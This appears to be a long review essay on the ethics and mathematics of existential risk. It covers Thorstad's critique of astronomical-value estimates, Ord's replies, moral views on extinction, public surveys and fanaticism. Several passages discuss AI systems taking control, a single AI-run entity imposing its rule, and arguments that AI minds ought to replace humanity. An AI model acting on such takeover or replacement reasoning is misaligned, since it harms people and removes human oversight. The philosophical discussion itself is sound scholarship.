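| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

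Two figures in the top row differ from Thorstad's. He prints $5 for the upper original estimate, but the inputs he lists give 50 cents. He also prints $13 in the last column, which would require biological risk to be larger than total risk.

The best global health charities save a life-year for about $100. By that standard, the one-century cut is competitive only if biological risk is at the high end and total risk is low. Thorstad adds in a footnote that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk and the size of the future separately and then multiplied them, although a riskier world has a shorter expected future. Ord wished that Thorstad had developed this criticism further.

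The same correction applies to Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate that $100 spent on AI risk saves 100 lives in expectation. If ten billion people live in each century and the total risk stays at 20 per cent a century, surviving this century is worth only 5 × 10¹⁰ lives, and the estimate falls to 0.05 lives, still twice as many as $100 spent on bed nets saves. If the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10 per cent instead of the 0.1 per cent they assumed, and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, the estimate rises to five lives. So constant high risk removes the astronomical margin, but AI work might still save more lives per dollar than bed nets.

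Ord sees little difference between the background-risk objection and the one about cumulative risk. He thinks it is reasonable to assume humanity will last as long as a typical species, and more contentious to assume that risk stays high. Even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would add more than a million years to humanity's expected lifespan. Another commenter asked why persistent high risk should be the more contentious assumption, and called this the central point of disagreement.

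The objection about population is that far fewer people may live in a region than it could support. The global fertility rate has fallen from more than five births per woman in 1965 to about 2.3. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which it settles at 1.66. In that projection, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing kills humanity first. With 30 billion future people, Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ cut in risk is worth 300 lives. If this projection is right, raising birth rates could matter more than preventing extinction, and wars or famines that permanently reduce the population could do a sizeable fraction of the damage that extinction would.

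Thorstad considers two reasons why fertility might recover. Groups that have many children could become a larger share of the population, but fertility is falling in those groups too, and children do not reliably copy their parents' family size. Technology could make raising children easier, but washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours did not stop the decline.

He also tests a much more optimistic model by Christian Tarsney, in which humanity starts settling other star systems a thousand years from now and expands at a tenth of the speed of light. In this model, spending on extinction risk beats a good global health programme if extinction risk after settlement begins is below about 1.3 per cent per century. If each colony instead takes a thousand years to fill up before its people move on to a star five light-years away, that threshold falls to about 0.15 per cent.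 Populations of digital minds might expand much faster, especially if someone designed them to want to expand.

Ord says the number of people a region can support is a rough but defensible guide to its long-run population, and probably a better one than extending current trends for millions of years. He says adding scenarios of permanent decline would not change the expected value much, because the average depends mostly on the scenarios with huge populations. He also objects to the word "mistakes" for what he regards as disputed modelling assumptions. His objection seems fair for population and long-run risk, because nobody has good evidence about either over such long periods. Thorstad thanked him for the comments but did not answer them in the thread.

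### A small chance of lasting safety

Ord's replies all argue that, because nobody knows what the risk will be in a thousand years, we should average over the possibilities, which gives the safest futures most of the weight. In the earlier example, a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk is worth 0.1v if the risk stays at 20 per cent forever and 200v if it falls to 0.01 per cent after this century. Someone who gives the first case a 99 per cent probability and the second 1 per cent should value the cut at about 2.1v, twenty-one times its value in the first case.

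Unless the hopeful case has a probability below about 1 in 2,000, it outweighs the gloomy one. Thorstad describes the arguments for a time of perils as inconclusive, but an inconclusive argument can easily leave someone believing that its conclusion has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being true. His models show how much depends on the time of perils hypothesis, but not that it is improbable enough to ignore.

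The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes this reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. The blogger supposes a 10 per cent chance that near-zero risk is achievable and a 10 per cent chance that nothing else destroys humanity on the way there. Together these divide the value of preventing a catastrophe by 100, which makes little difference if the future might hold 10⁵² people. For Thorstad's correction to matter, the probability of a huge future would have to fall about as fast as its size grows, and the blogger sees no reason for such confidence. The blogger also argues that a civilisation that lasts only 10,000 years could still create enormous value by running great numbers of happy digital minds.

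One commenter on the post objected that in ordinary life larger promised rewards often do have smaller expected payoffs, and saw no reason why astronomical offers should be an exception. Another said that the reply changes the original argument, which was only that dangerous technology threatens a great many future people. The new argument also requires a technology that can remove nearly all other risks, and some chance that people use it well and then choose to have a vast population. This is much harder to argue to a donor, and it will not persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible.

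Thorstad did not join that discussion, although he had gone through all three alleged mistakes in a 2025 interview, Bio(un)ethical's *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*. His 2023 paper contains a partial answer. He argues there that if researchers overlooked at least three factors that change the result by orders of magnitude, they have probably overlooked others, so nobody should put much trust in the current totals. Mathers, who finds very low long-run risk much less far-fetched than Thorstad does, has some sympathy with this argument. But an overlooked factor could also make prevention more valuable, not less.

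### Risk by the year

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for the research group Rethink Priorities, extends Ord's model to risks and values that can change every year. The chance of surviving through a given year is the product of the chances of surviving that year and each year before it. The expected value of the future is the sum of each year's value multiplied by that chance. An action's effect can also last for any number of years, and Muñoz Morán calls this duration its persistence.

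In one example, extinction risk is 0.2229 per cent a year for the first century (20 per cent in total) and 0.01 per cent a year after that. The world ends after 10,000 years in any case. Without intervention, the expected future is worth about 5,117 years like the present one. Halving the risk for the next five years raises this by 28.6 years.

The next table uses a far smaller intervention, which reduces risk by 0.01 per cent of its level for five years. Values are measured in years of the world as it is today. In the logistic case, value grows rapidly and then levels out at a high ceiling.

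| How risk changes | Constant value | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 | 180 |
| One perilous period, then low | 0.0089 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two perilous periods | 0.0073 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradual exponential decline | 0.0005 | 0.56 | 203 |

A second perilous period, such as a later encounter with hostile aliens, removes only about a fifth of the value, so the argument can still hold if danger returns briefly. A gradual decline in risk barely improves on constant risk, at least at the rate the report assumes. Thorstad says a steep decline works much like a time of perils and needs the same kind of defence, because technology is usually thought to drive the risk and is advancing quickly.

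The logistic column supports the point in Bentham's Bulldog's post about short-lived civilisations. Even under constant risk, a tiny five-year reduction in risk is worth 180 years of the present world, because value rises steeply before extinction becomes likely. Thorstad's linear and quadratic models leave this possibility out. However, this figure depends on the assumed ceiling on value and on how soon the growth starts.

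The longer a reduction in risk lasts, the less value each extra year adds. If there is one perilous period and value stays constant over time, extending the reduction from 5 to 50 years makes it ten times as valuable, but extending it from 50 to 500 only slightly more than doubles its value. Muñoz Morán doubts that the effects of many interventions last beyond 50 years, since politics and technology change and someone else might have taken the same step later anyway.

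### What could end the perilous period

Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will end the time of perils by becoming wiser. Thorstad replies that neither explains how wisdom would reduce the risk as far or as fast as the argument requires. One virtue Ord hopes for is international unity. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's people started to care about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as many people to protect. It might then take existential risk twenty times as seriously, but the time of perils hypothesis requires the risk to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Thorstad is also unconvinced by Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies spend more on safety.

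Even if one generation became wise, later ones would have to stay wise. If this century carries a one-in-ten risk and the goal is an average of one in a million, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to that level. Ord, who praised Thorstad's treatment of this problem, has proposed a constitution for humanity that would hold each generation to a share of a limited budget of existential risk.

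Settling space would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts all natural risks combined at one in ten thousand per century, against a total risk of one in six, so removing them would hardly change the total. Most of his estimate comes from engineered pandemics and misaligned AI (AI with goals that conflict with ours), and Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from either. Settlements around other stars might be safer, since being light-years away would give them time to prepare. But it will probably take millennia to establish them, and at 20 per cent risk per century the chance of surviving another two thousand years is about 1 per cent.

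Mathers thinks about sixty colonies with plans to expand would bring the risk below 1 in 100,000 per century, and a thousand would bring it much lower, though he makes an exception for AI. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, Rendall (2024) also worries that humanity will not last without "a real game-changer".

Many people who accept the hypothesis expect that game-changer to be AI. A superintelligence that shared human aims might detect engineered viruses, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. An AI powerful enough to hunt down settlers on other planets would probably also be powerful enough to protect them if it were on their side. *High risk, low reward* mentions this possibility only in a footnote, setting it aside as too large a subject for the paper. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) likewise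 criticizes only arguments that do not appeal to AI. This is a large gap, because people who think existential risk is very high this century usually think so because of AI, which also gives them a reason to expect the danger to pass.

AI also fits the century-by-century models badly. Nuclear weapons are a danger for as long as they exist, but much of the risk from AI may come from a single transition, when systems first become powerful enough to take control. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance in each century that this transition happens, that it goes fatally wrong half the time, and that the only other risk is 0.01 per cent per century after it is over. The risk is then one in six per century until the transition comes. If that risk continued, humanity would have less than a 3 per cent chance of surviving twenty centuries, but because it ends with the transition, the chance is about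 even. A 10 per cent relative cut in the chance that a transition this century goes wrong would be worth about 167v, compared with 0.1v for the same relative cut in this century's risk if a one-in-six risk continued forever.

The example's weak point is its assumption that risk is tiny afterwards. A superintelligence could also invent new weapons, or rival superintelligences could fight. According to a footnote by Thorstad, Bostrom suggests that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every existential risk. Such an entity could prevent extinction for a billion years while imposing a terrible way of life on everyone, and that future would still count as safe in models where extinction is the only risk.

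## Why the end of humanity would be bad, on different moral views

Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument, but many people who want to prevent human extinction do not accept it. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that people who agree extinction would be a tragedy agree much less about why. This disagreement has practical consequences because some reasons for preventing extinction get stronger with the number of people who could live in the future, while others would be just as strong if humanity had only a few centuries left.

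### Dying out and being extinct

Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates Going Extinct, the process in which the last people die, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or cut lives short. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, the badness of extinction lies entirely in how it happens. A catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week gets worse with each death and no worse after the last. On a further-loss view, such as Parfit's, the last death makes the catastrophe much worse, because something beyond the victims' lives is then lost for good. Pro-extinctionists usually agree that the deaths are terrible, but think a world without people is better than one with them.

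The views differ most clearly when nobody dies early. Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children, and the last people die peacefully of old age. An equivalence theorist sees nothing bad in this. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

Torres, who mostly holds an equivalence view, still thinks there are very strong reasons to prevent an extinction catastrophe. Besides killing people, such a catastrophe might cause a kind of despair that other disasters do not, because the victims could not console themselves that life would go on elsewhere.

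### The total view and its price

The total view is the best-known further-loss view. Its appeal is that if a happy life is good, a world with many of them seems better than a barren one. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, points out that almost everyone would prefer our world of eight billion people to a world with one person who was slightly better off than our average, which suggests that the number of people matters.

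The main objection to the total view is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Suppose world A has 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each, and world Z has 11 trillion people with a wellbeing of 0.1 each, so that their lives are barely worth living. A's total is 1 trillion and Z's is 1.1 trillion, so the total view ranks Z higher. One reply, given in the textbook chapter, is that the view need not recommend huge populations in practice, because crowding may make lives worse. That is true, but the objection is to ranking Z above A at all, whatever the view recommends in practice.

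Someone who only wants to defend preventing extinction has a better reply. Parfit's last step compares a good future with no future at all, and one can think that A is far better than nothing without thinking that Z is better than A. A critical-level view, for example, subtracts a threshold from each person's wellbeing. With a threshold of 10, each person in A contributes 90 and each person in Z contributes −9.9. A is then worth 900 billion, so losing it would still be an enormous loss, and Z is far worse than an empty world. But on this view people whose lives are worth living can make the world worse, and extinction could be preferable to a long future of modestly happy people. An average view also avoids the repugnant conclusion. It implies that extinction is a further loss only if later people would have been happier than the average so far, and that it hardly matters how many of them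 there would have been.

Owen Clifton raises a different difficulty in a paper. Losing a utopia seems terrible and losing a dystopia does not seem terrible at all, but a large enough dystopia could contain more net happiness than a small utopia. Clifton considers whether the value of rational activity is a better explanation of why extinction would be bad than the sum of happiness.

### Who is worse off?

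The best argument for a person-affecting view is that a harm requires a victim, and someone who is never conceived cannot be one. Bostrom's 2026 model of AI development starts from such a view.

The main objection to person-affecting views is Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose a country can conserve its natural resources or use them up. Its choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after two centuries nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. If the country uses up the resources and life becomes much harder, but still worth living, the people living then are no worse off than if it had conserved them, because they would not otherwise have existed. A strict person-affecting view therefore implies that using up the resources was not wrong.

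Most people find this hard to accept. One fix is to add that, if the same number of people will exist either way, it is worse if the people who exist are worse off. This handles the resources case, assuming equal populations, but it doesn't apply to extinction, which changes the number of people. So the non-identity problem is a strong reason to give up the strict view, but it doesn't prove that the absence of later people is a loss.

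Another difficulty comes from the Asymmetry, the common view that creating a miserable life makes the world worse but creating a happy one does not make it better. Southan, in a *Summary* of Mogensen's paper *Do not go gentle*, describes how this seems to lead to antinatalism, the view that people should not have children. Any long future will include some miserable lives. If 1 per cent of 10¹⁶ future lives were miserable, 10¹⁴ lives would count against that future and none would count in its favour, so extinction would seem better.

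Mogensen argues that this case for antinatalism rests on a mistake about what it means for happy lives to be neutral. Suppose we could create someone with a wellbeing of 50, or the same person with a wellbeing of 80. If each addition left the world exactly as good as before, the two additions would be equally good. But 80 is better than 50. So adding a "neutral" life must make the world neither better nor worse, yet not exactly as good as before. A future with many happy lives and a few miserable ones may likewise be neither better nor worse than an empty world, so the argument for antinatalism fails.

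The philosopher John Broome had already called this sort of neutrality "greedy", because adding enough neutral lives can cancel out something clearly bad. It also adds little to the case for saving humanity, because if a future is neither better nor worse than no future, its happy lives are not a reason to bring it about.

The South African philosopher David Benatar accepts the antinatalist conclusion. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad unless someone is deprived of it. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, because existence brings bad as well as good and non-existence brings nothing bad. His best argument for this asymmetry is that it explains ordinary judgements, such as why people feel sorry for those who suffer in distant countries but don't mourn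 the absence of happy people on Mars.

On this account, a life of eighty blissful years and one pinprick would still be a net harm, which many readers take as a sign that the argument is flawed. The judgements about Mars and about having children may also have simpler explanations, for instance that parents have a special duty not to harm a child but no duty to have one. Still, Benatar does not support killing people. As Torres explains, he accepts only a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, and he would allow some births so that the last generation suffers less.

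### What people could reasonably reject

Extinction could also be bad without being wrong, or wrong for reasons that have little to do with how much value disappears. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, asks about wrongness, using T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On that theory, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four possible complaints about extinction:

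- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- Rational life and civilisation would be lost.
- Existing people would suffer pain or death.
- Existing people would suffer psychological trauma.

She admits only the complaints about pain, death and trauma, because only these belong to someone who could make them. Someone who never exists has no standpoint from which to reject a principle, and civilisation is not a person. On her view, it would be gravely wrong to let an asteroid hit the Earth, but not wrong for humanity to end voluntarily if this harmed nobody.

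Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, broadly accept the reasons that Finneron-Burns allows but dispute the exclusion of merely possible people's interests. They argue that nothing inherent in this kind of contractualism stops its supporters from giving weight to those interests, and that excluding them therefore needs a separate argument.

Even if they are right, contractualism may not support Bostrom's conclusion. Scanlon's version compares individuals' complaints one at a time, without adding them together. One possible person's complaint about never living would therefore gain no weight from the 10¹⁶ others who could make the same complaint, and it would be weighed against the complaint of someone who is about to die.

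### Reasons that do not depend on adding up lives

Robert Merrihew Adams disagreed with Parfit about the basis for concern for future people. In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a review of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, Adams (1989) proposed basing this concern on commitment to a project that the human race shares. The project includes the search for knowledge, artistic traditions, hopes for a more just and peaceful society, and people's interest in the lives of their children and grandchildren. Much of its value depends on continuity. A person cares about the shape of their whole life as well as how pleasant each day is, and Adams thought we can care about the course of human history in the same way.

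The appeal to a shared human project explains why ending humanity now would be a loss even if everyone agreed to it, and why learning that happy strangers existed in another galaxy would be no comfort. But some people don't share the project and may feel no loyalty to it. Projects can also be finished or abandoned. If the reason to go on is that physics is incomplete, that reason ends when physics is complete, though hopes for one's grandchildren are less likely to run out.

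The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from what matters to people already alive. *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. Scheffler expects that many of them would lose interest in much of what they do, even though the disaster would not shorten their lives. A cancer researcher whose work would take decades to produce results would have little reason to continue, and even reading or singing might come to seem hollow. Scheffler expects a similar reaction if everyone became infertile but no one died early. If he is right, much of people's interest in their own lives depends on the assumption that others will live after them.

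He adds that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. Torres quotes his list of things extinction would end, including graceful dancing, warm family celebrations and hilarious jokes.

An equivalence theorist can accept the claim about despair, since it concerns the suffering of people alive now. The claim about wanting things to last goes further, because the loss it describes continues after the last person dies. Neither claim gives the distant future enormous weight, though, since people already know that humanity will end some day and still compose symphonies. Confidence in the next few centuries may be enough to sustain them.

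Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial and arise from the attachments and projects of its final few generations. He also expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending it, so our descendants might face a tragic choice between the two.

Johann Frick's account depends least on anyone's attitudes. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the fitting response to such value is to sustain it. People who care about tigers want tigers to continue to exist, but don't usually think a billion tigers would be a million times better than a thousand. The same attitude towards humanity explains why extinction would be a special loss, without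 implying a duty to produce as many people as possible.

But it is not obvious that a species has value beyond that of its members and what they do. Asking people to have children for humanity's sake may also seem strange, especially if those children would have hard lives. And the account does not by itself determine how much people today should sacrifice so that humanity can last another million years instead of another thousand.

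### A strong duty or an overriding one

| View | Would a voluntary, painless end be bad? | Why prevent a catastrophe that kills everyone? | Does the reason grow with the number of future lives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Yes, if future lives would be good | The deaths, and all the lives that would never begin | Yes, without limit |
| Simple person-affecting view | Not if existing people are no worse off | The deaths and suffering | No |
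| Finneron-Burns | Not wrong if it harms nobody | Existing people could reject any principle allowing it | No |
| Benatar | No, it would be better than continuing | The deaths and suffering | No, since more lives mean more harm |
| Adams | Yes | The end of a shared project, besides the deaths | Hardly |
| Scheffler | Yes | The loss of what people value, besides the deaths | Hardly |
| Frick | Yes | The loss of humanity itself, besides the deaths | Hardly |

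Every view in the table supports a strong duty to prevent a violent extinction. If only existing people count, reducing the risk by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. That is comparable to the toll of malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, or 60 million over a century at that rate. If future lives count as well, as on the total view, reducing the risk by that much does far more good than preventing those malaria deaths.

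Adams, Scheffler and Frick give reasons to add something to the 80 million, perhaps a great deal, but no formula for how much. Nothing in their accounts requires the added amount to be a million times larger. A person could consistently think that humanity's survival is worth great sacrifices and still refuse to neglect the sick for its sake.

In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener reaches a similar position with a different argument. He argues that caring as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. He thinks this undermines the strongest versions of longtermism, but that we should still do much more for the far future than we do now.

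### What the public thinks

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about which difference is greater. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* with a slightly altered version of his comparison. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more believable. They then asked participants who had ranked the outcomes in that order whether the first difference or the second was greater, and counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

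In the main study, researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question. One version replaced people with zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. The last described that future as better than today in every conceivable way, without war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans, and ran two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause.

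| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | British | American | Oxford students | Existential-risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

So Parfit was right about other people's first reaction. Schubert and colleagues think people react this way because they focus on the immediate victims and neglect what happens later. The reminder is the best evidence for this, since it more than doubled the share in both countries without including any information about how good the future would be. The sterilisation result is less secure, because the difference from the plain version was not statistically significant among Americans. The zebra result may arise partly because people tend to value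 wild animals as species and humans as individuals.

The percentages leave out everyone who gave a different ranking. Among all British participants, 19 per cent found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version and 39 per cent did with the reminder, which is still a large change.

Participants who read the version with the very good future also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so someone moved by Adams's reasons could have chosen the same answer as a utilitarian. The result therefore doesn't show that most people hold the total view once they think about it. In an earlier study, 183 Americans were asked whether a new happy person makes the world better, and their average answer was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

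In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people directly about priority rather than repeating Parfit's comparison. In surveys from 2022 to 2024, between 66 and 70 per cent of American and Chinese participants said extinction within the next century would be bad. About 63 per cent of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above transport and car crashes.

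The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent but said it would have to be 30 per cent for preventing extinction to be the top priority. In China, the figures were 15 and 40 per cent. In one experiment, researchers first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but did not change how participants ranked extinction against other issues. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected-value reasoning did not change participants' priorities either.

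Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed. Another possibility is that many participants hold something like the positions of Scheffler or Frick, on which extinction is a terrible loss but multiplying probabilities by the number of future people is irrelevant. The survey results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### If AI minds took humanity's place

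All these views become harder to apply if humans disappear but something else flourishes. Bostrom's broad definition of humanity could include even a superintelligence that killed everyone. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to cover descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Torres points out that on such definitions the destruction of *Homo sapiens* might not count as human extinction, and would be closer to genocide than to the murder of everyone. Two people who say they want to prevent human extinction may therefore want incompatible things. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns (2024) finds no clear agreement among philosophers about what the word means.

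Some people would welcome humanity's replacement by artificial beings. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that if we could, with comparatively little sacrifice, create artificial beings whose lives were much better than ours, we should arrange for our own extinction so that they can have the planet's resources. In a *Call for Abstracts* (2025) for a journal issue on the subject, Torres uses "Silicon Valley pro-extinctionism" for the view that AI or some other posthuman ought to replace our species.

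Shiller's argument is hard to reject on the total view. If wellbeing is equally valuable in any kind of mind, a world of flourishing AI minds is not an existential catastrophe and may be a great improvement. Even the violent death of eight billion people would be a loss less than a millionth as large as the value of 10¹⁶ good artificial lives. Many people will take that as a reason to doubt the total view, or at least to think that outcomes are not all that matters.

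On a person-affecting view, good lives for AI systems could not make up for killing existing people. But this view gives no reason to object to a gradual replacement in which people willingly have fewer children and nobody is worse off. If the AI systems can suffer, Benatar should object to creating them too. For Frick, the answer depends on whether AI minds would continue humanity or only replace it with something else of value, as a new cathedral might replace an old one without preserving it. Adams's view more readily allows for AI successors, since machines might be continuing the shared project if they took up human science, music and arguments about justice, though not if they were merely as happy and had no interest in any of it.

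It is also hard to know whether AI successors would have lives that matter. In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Mogensen argued that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral consideration. If so, even a reliable test for consciousness would not settle whether a world of AI systems had value. Nobody could undo the replacement of humanity if that world turned out to have none.

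Shiller's argument also depends on humans and AI minds competing for the same resources. They may compete on Earth, but this is much less plausible if AI minds can settle space. If AI minds settled the whole Virgo Supercluster, they would give up only about a ten-trillionth of the available resources by leaving the Sun and its planets to humans. A defender of the total view can therefore hope for vast numbers of happy AI minds while seeing almost no benefit in the disappearance of existing people.

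## Deciding under tiny probabilities, unknown effects and moral doubt

People who agree that extinction would be an enormous loss can still disagree about how much to give up for a small chance of preventing it. Suppose a donor can either save a million people for certain or fund a project with one chance in 10²⁰ of saving a future that would contain 10³⁰ happy lives. The project's expected value is 10³⁰ × 10⁻²⁰, or 10¹⁰ lives, ten thousand times that of the certain rescue. But if the donor chooses the project, it will almost certainly fail, and the million people will die without anyone else being saved.

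Preferring the project is an example of fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines this as the view that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value must accept this view, because V only needs to be larger than v/ε.

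### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by a thousandth. After 700 exchanges the chance is about a half. After 50,000, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

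Each exchange looks worth making, yet making all of them looks mad. Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts them all reckless, which means much the same as fanatical. Someone who stops is timid, because they turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a slight fall in its probability. The only other alternative is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each ticket could then be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. This is enough for the proof, since a finite number of slight reductions will take a probability from certainty to any level above zero.

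A timid person might think that value has an upper limit. Suppose 10¹⁰ extra happy years would bring a life very close to that limit. Then a coin toss that gives either 10¹⁰ happy years or an hour of misery would be better than one that gives either 10⁸⁰ happy years or an hour and one second of misery. The limit also makes the value of helping people depend on things nobody can affect. If enough good lives in distant galaxies had already brought total value near the limit, ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost no value.

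Ordinary risk aversion does not prevent recklessness. A person who would rather save ten lives for certain than take an even chance of saving nine or eleven is risk-averse, but might still accept all the devil's exchanges. An aversion strong enough to make them refuse would also give odd results in cases like the coin toss.

Recklessness also has implausible consequences. In the St Petersburg game, a player has a half chance of winning 2 units of value, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on forever. The expected value is infinite, so a reckless player would swap any amount they had just won for another go. The game is then better than every one of its possible outcomes, which is hard to make sense of. Reckless people must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine distant descendants who could build a utopia but instead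 devote nearly all their resources to seeking infinite value, even though they are almost sure it is impossible.

Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is the least bad option. He argues that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable, citing an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss. That is a good reason to distrust the instinct to ignore a 1 per cent chance, but a weaker reason to distrust the instinct to ignore a chance of 10⁻²⁰. He also uses a chain of trades much like the devil's, though he concedes that an opponent could reject one link without giving up much. He puts more weight on the objection about remote events. In his version, rejecting fanaticism makes the right choice today depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

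### Ignoring small probabilities

The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton propose treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Smith argues that people with limited time cannot work with exact probabilities, so any rule for making decisions must allow some margin of error. If people may ignore outcomes with probability zero, they may also ignore outcomes with a probability slightly above zero. Wilkinson replies that the new threshold also needs a margin of error, as does each threshold after it, until people may ignore every outcome.

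Monton argues that people live only once, and not for long enough to expect long shots to pay off. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when people are deciding about their own lives. In moral decisions, he says, what matters is how the whole world goes, and so many people make choices that even very long shots will pay off for somebody. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, also appeals to long series of decisions, arguing that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer that we consistently maximise expected value. These replies are less convincing for extinction than for medicine or road safety, because a thousand projects to prevent the same catastrophe all concern one future, and if that future is lost, no later success can make up for it.

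It is also hard to state a discounting rule that works. In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large N. If N is 999,998, there are a million equally likely results and the average prize is about $500,000. But a player who ignores every outcome with a probability below one in 100,000 would ignore all of them. A better rule, tail discounting, ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores both ends up to some small total probability, except to break ties. Beckstead and Thomas object that under this rule, a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life that falls just above it. Petra Kosonen explains in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that someone who follows the rule can also end up paying for something they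 could have kept for free.

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* answers that the more general difficulties also affect fanaticism, so they give little reason to abandon common sense. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) concludes that a rational person may adopt any of a range of attitudes to extreme risks, excluding only the most thorough forms of fanaticism and of its opposite. This seems roughly right, because every exact rule proposed so far has unappealing results in some cases. On this view, a donor may either take or refuse the 10⁻²⁰ gamble.

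### Does reducing AI risk depend on tiny probabilities?

Many experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent or more, and even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent is not tiny. But the chance that one grant or one career would prevent such a catastrophe is tiny.

Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone this century is 2 per cent, and keep Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion of careful spending would remove a hundredth of the risk. A $10 million grant then lowers the risk by 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 500,000. With eight billion people alive, that saves 16,000 lives in expectation, compared with 2,500 if the money is spent on bed nets. The estimate excludes everyone not yet born. Although one in 500,000 is a small probability, people wear seat belts on short drives to guard against smaller ones.

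As in Greaves and MacAskill's own estimate, the weak point is the assumption about what $1 billion would achieve. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to support a definite probability for a very unlikely outcome, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round the probability down to zero. A donor with no evidence that a particular grant would affect the risk could reasonably do the same. This objection is better than a general rule of ignoring small probabilities, because a grant-maker can answer it with evidence about the project.

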